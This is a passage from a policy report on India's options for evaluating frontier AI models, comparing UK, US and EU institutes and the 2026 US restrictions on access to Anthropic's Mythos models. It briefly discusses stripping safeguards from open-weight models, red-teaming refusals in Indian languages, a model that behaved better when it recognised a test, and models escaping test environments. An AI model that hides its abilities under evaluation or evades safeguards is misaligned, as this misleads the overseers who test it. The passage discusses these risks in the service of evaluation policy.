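Governments are also poorly prepared to exchange warnings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, reviewed public information on 24 countries. Most had done better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

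### Britain's offer

In April 2026 Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that Britain would work more closely on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other governments had become interested after the UK institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall did not name India. The government had earlier promised Parliament that it would share the institute's research with "our allies", but it is unclear whether that includes India when the findings are sensitive.

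Canada has gone furthest in pooling money. In July 2025 its institute put C$1 million into a British-run fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend (Government of Canada, 2025). That is a tenth of the institute's average annual spending under its original budget. McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern see the fund as a first step towards joint testing, which would save both countries from paying for the same work twice. India could make a similar offer and contribute something Britain lacks, such as graders in a dozen Indian languages.

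A broader arrangement may follow from the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026. Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks among the compact's subjects. India belongs to the G20, so it would take part in negotiating the text, which it can't do in the International Network. The compact is only a proposal so far.

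### The EU AI Office

Of these arrangements, only Europe's includes legal power over developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026).

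France mostly doesn't need INESIA to check that frontier developers obey the AI Act, because the Commission does that for all 27 member states. But the Act leaves national security to national governments, and national regulators remain responsible for most AI products built on top of the models. The Commission may also call on outside experts for its evaluations, and those experts need somewhere to train. A coordinating body such as INESIA suits this division of labour, while a second full-scale frontier laboratory in Paris would be harder to justify.

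India has no vote in the EU and no right to see what the AI Office finds, but it might benefit anyway. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. Iradukunda argues in a 2025 paper that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and that customers everywhere would get the safer version because making a separate model for each market is expensive. Christoph argues in a 2026 paper that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documents about its risks.

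Both could be right. If the Commission makes a developer train a model to refuse requests for malware, Indians will probably get that protection too. But the Commission may never share the report on what the model did before the change. India would then get some of the safety benefits without the information its regulators need to decide whether a hospital or a power company should use the model.

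### Preparing at home

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that even Europe can do much to change frontier models. He argues that a developer facing a burdensome foreign rule will ask the American government for help and usually get it. In his view, foreign technology rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and more of them pay attention now. Middle powers that keep trying to change the models will, he argues, use up scarce experts and political goodwill on a goal they can't reach.

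Leicht argues that middle powers should prepare for AI's effects at home. Criminals may turn AI against rich middle powers first, because those countries have money to steal and governments that are slower to build defences. Since these governments can't control the models, they should pay for better cyber defences and protection against biological attack, and plan for lost jobs. On this reasoning, India would benefit more from spending an extra ₹100 crore on security teams at its banks and hospitals than on a laboratory to test unreleased models.

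Leicht wrote before the Commission's new powers took effect, and four months is too short to tell whether they will change how companies build models. But Leicht's argument is persuasive for a country without such powers. An Indian evaluation is unlikely to make an American company redesign a model.

But influencing developers is only one reason to test. A government that wants to defend its banks has to know which attacks current models can carry out, or it may spend money on the wrong defences. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) similarly advises even countries that tie themselves closely to one superpower's technology to keep enough expertise to "integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems", in case the terms of the relationship get worse.

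Leicht's own plan for buying AI also needs such people. *Import Imperatives* recommends national agreements with several foreign developers, so that no supplier can raise prices or cut off access too easily. One risk it lists is that a supplier stops providing the full-strength version of its model. A ministry would have trouble proving this from complaints alone. If its testers had run the same 500 tasks when the contract was signed and again six months later, a fall in the success rate from 80% to 65% would be good evidence. The ministry could also use these tests to check whether a rival's model could take over the work. India could start this testing with an ordinary customer account.

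## Whether a middle power can get frontier models to test

A government can use an ordinary customer account to check whether a supplier's model has got worse, but it needs the developer's permission to find out what a new model can do before it goes on sale. In 2026 it became clear that governments may also need permission from the US government. The choice between building an institute and relying on others depends largely on who can get this access. If developers will work with many governments, an Indian institute could usefully test models before release. But if they will work with only one or two, India would be paying for a laboratory with no unreleased models to test, and would do better to work closely with a government that has access to them.

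### What each level of access allows

| Access | What testers get | What they can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | The finished product, with its safeguards, on the same terms as any customer | Test released models, including in local languages |
| Restricted partner access | A powerful model that the developer keeps off general sale, for an agreed purpose | Usually defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software; evaluation only if the terms allow it |
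| Pre-release access | A near-final version before launch | Test for dangerous abilities and language gaps while the developer can still fix them |
| Safeguards removed, or access to internals | A version that doesn't refuse requests, or a view of the model's parameters and internal activity | Measure the model's full ability and look for behaviour that its answers hide |

Interpreting other people's results depends on getting their reports, not on access to the model.

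Early access to the finished product can still leave testers unsure how dangerous a model is. If it refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, that shows only that the safeguard held on that attempt. The model may still be able to give a correct answer, and someone may find a way around the safeguard a week after launch, so testers want a version that doesn't refuse. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, as Qwen3 did in Kannada. Access to a model's internals may help here, because researchers can look for signs of that recognition.

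Even Britain relies on developers' consent for all of this. In the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) described the UK institute's testing of models before and after release as voluntary collaboration with developers. The institute had tested more than 30 models by then.

### The turn from safety to security

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, a UK government paper, argued that states should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" because developers had no common standard for their own tests. It added that only governments could test for threats to national security, since that work requires very sensitive knowledge.

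When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it made the second purpose the main one. The new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and no longer included bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept studying models that might act against people's wishes. Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Some research on social effects also continued, including a large study of how AI persuades people.

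The American change was more political. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute and made it the government's main contact for companies that want voluntary testing. He directed it to focus its evaluations on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on foreign AI systems that might contain backdoors, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

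The change probably improved these bodies' work on cyberattacks and weapons, which no middle power could easily replace. But neither body is likely to tell India whether a chatbot treats castes differently, so India would have to test for that itself.

Security work also tends to be secret. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but did not publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). So an official in Delhi who hears that a model passed an American review can't check what the reviewers tested or what counted as a pass.

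### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 the system still worked as Britain intended. The UK institute tested Claude Mythos, and within about a week of Anthropic announcing the model, ministers were using the results to warn companies. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* described Mythos as "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before.

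On 12 June the US government restricted Anthropic's next generation of models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was aimed at foreign users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the Commerce Department was concerned that people could bypass the models' guardrails.

Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that these were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The government later lifted the remaining restrictions, but it had already shown that it could cut foreigners off from a model without warning, whatever the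 developer had promised them.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK institute first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time an Anthropic model had missed British pre-release testing. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". In the same week, the UK institute tested OpenAI's Astra, a comparable model that OpenAI itself rated "critical" for cybersecurity.

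The likely explanation is that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had tested them, as *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported three weeks later. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official also said that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

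The first reason is sensible. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a government will want time to fix its own systems before more people get the model. This reason explains the limits on Mythos 5.1 better than any limits on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Once such models are on sale, British testers can use them like anyone else, so withholding them beforehand mostly denies Britain the chance to find problems early. The claim that the policy covered every new model is also hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless US agencies had already finished testing it.

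On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the US had withdrawn the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) explained that developers could again give Britain early access without going against the administration. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reported that Britain regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan privately lobbied for it.

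*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days between the news of the request and the restoration of access. The gap for Anthropic's models was longer, about 40 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Setting up an institute takes far longer than either gap, but both are long compared with the days or weeks testers usually have before a launch.

The UK institute remains close to the centre of government, but this does not give it a legal right to see a model. On 29 November its directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham's office published it the next day, when he proposed the Manchester Compact. He also warned that AI could soon operate without human control and called for urgent international agreement (Woollacott,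 *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026).

These events weaken the arguments on both sides of the Indian debate. A country that relied on Britain would have received no early warning from it about Mythos 5.1. But an Indian institute would probably have had no early warning either, since the US government was turning away Britain, a close ally with three years of testing experience.

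### India's access to Mythos

India also had to go through the US government. On 3 July, a week after the US allowed Mythos 5 back into American institutions, IT Secretary S. Krishnan said that India was talking to "American counterparts" about joining Project Glasswing. Anthropic's programme lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that India wanted to test its own critical systems.

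Krishnan also said that India had already started cybersecurity testing with the models it had, and that these could do around 60–70% of the work. That is a good reason not to wait, but the remaining risk is hard to judge from that figure. The other 30–40% may include the flaws that only the strongest models can find, which would matter most if an attacker got hold of such a model.

CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, later got access to Mythos. In early November, IT ministry sources said the agency would begin by experimenting and would "slowly route" systems to the model for testing, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that the agency is using limited data in an isolated environment. Anthropic has not published the terms of access.

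This access is useful, but CERT-In is using Mythos to examine Indian software, not evaluating the model itself. If Mythos finds 40 flaws in a payment system, engineers can fix them, but they can't tell how many others it missed or whether it would help a criminal who asked for the same thing. Evaluating the model requires tasks with known answers, repeated runs and attempts to get around its safeguards.

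If Anthropic's terms allow it, CERT-In could do some of this testing with what it already has. If its engineers put 50 known flaws into a copy of a government system and Mythos found 40, they could estimate its success rate at 80%, give or take 11 points. They could repeat the test with each new version. This would measure how well the model finds flaws in Indian systems, but not how well its safeguards work or whether it could help make a biological weapon.

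### Agreements with national institutes

AI companies made their strongest agreements early, with the US government. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Agreements with middle powers have been looser. Anthropic's October 2025 memorandum of cooperation with the Japanese institute mainly concerns evaluation methods. In a 2026 memorandum with Australia, Anthropic agreed to share findings about new models' abilities and risks, and to take part in joint evaluations with the Australian institute.

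As Anthropic described them, neither memorandum clearly promises the early access that the Americans obtained. Both are still useful, because a developer's findings can help officials prepare even if they never get access to the unreleased model, and working together on methods gives both sides a reason to trust each other with more. India could reasonably ask for what Australia got, since the Australian institute has a modest budget and is newer than India's plans for its own.

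### Open-weight models as a fallback

A middle power can get the deepest level of access to an open-weight model without asking anyone, and no foreign government can take back the copy it downloads. Testers who have the parameters can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, study its internal activity and repeat a test as often as they like.

But open-weight models trail the frontier. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models from China, performed about as well on cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

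Open models may have moved closer to the frontier in time while falling further behind in ability. In April the UK government cited the institute's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the slower pace, a model six to ten months behind had between 59% and 42% of the frontier's ability. At the faster pace, a model four to seven months behind has between 50% and 30%. This rough calculation assumes that both estimates measure the same thing and that the faster pace has continued.

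India waited about four to seven months for Mythos, which is also how far open models lag behind frontier models. At that lag, open models as good as the original version of Mythos would have arrived between August and November 2026, around the time CERT-In got access. But Mythos was an unusually large advance, so open models may have taken longer to match it.

Testing open models is a poor substitute for testing a particular closed one. DeepSeek's answers can't show whether Anthropic's safeguards work in Telugu, or whether OpenAI's next model will try to escape its test environment. Open models are more useful for judging the threat from ordinary criminals, who can also download them and run them where no company is watching. If an open model can break into a copy of an Indian bank's network today, the bank should assume attackers can do the same. Testing open models is the right way to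 judge that threat, even for a country with excellent access to closed ones.

### What could secure access

India's large market gives developers a reason to cooperate but has less influence on the US government. In June, Anthropic suspended two of its best models worldwide. Losing Indian customers for a few weeks as well would hardly have changed that decision. Market size is more useful for getting better terms on models a company already wants to sell in India.

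India could pass a law making evaluation a condition of sale, as EU law allows. Britain has no such law, and in a letter published by the UK Parliament in September, a House of Commons committee chair asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face break-in. A sales rule would have little effect on models that aren't sold in India. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so such a rule would have given it no reason to provide the model for testing. For products sold in India, the law could require developers to provide full test reports and a version of the model without safeguards, which testers can't get through a customer account.

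Contracts could help sooner. A ministry that buys thousands of accounts can ask for permission to probe safeguards without being cut off, notice before the developer changes the model, and a few weeks to test each new version before officials have to use it. A contract can't make a company defy an American export order, but it can require prompt notice and a refund if one arrives.

For the most dangerous models, India would probably need an agreement with the US government as well as the developer. The agreement could name CERT-In or the new institute as a trusted partner and set a deadline for the American review, after which Indian testers would get the model. A firm deadline would be more useful than a general promise to cooperate.

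The US government would want to know that India could keep an unreleased model secure. The concern is fair, but the developers have the same weakness. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

Even a good agreement might not last, since the US government changed its position on foreign access several times between June and October. Britain could point to an institute that had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, which is useful to developers too. India has no comparable record, but it could start one without anyone's permission by using Indian languages to find ways around the safeguards of released models, reporting them privately to the developers, and offering to run the same tests on the next model before launch.
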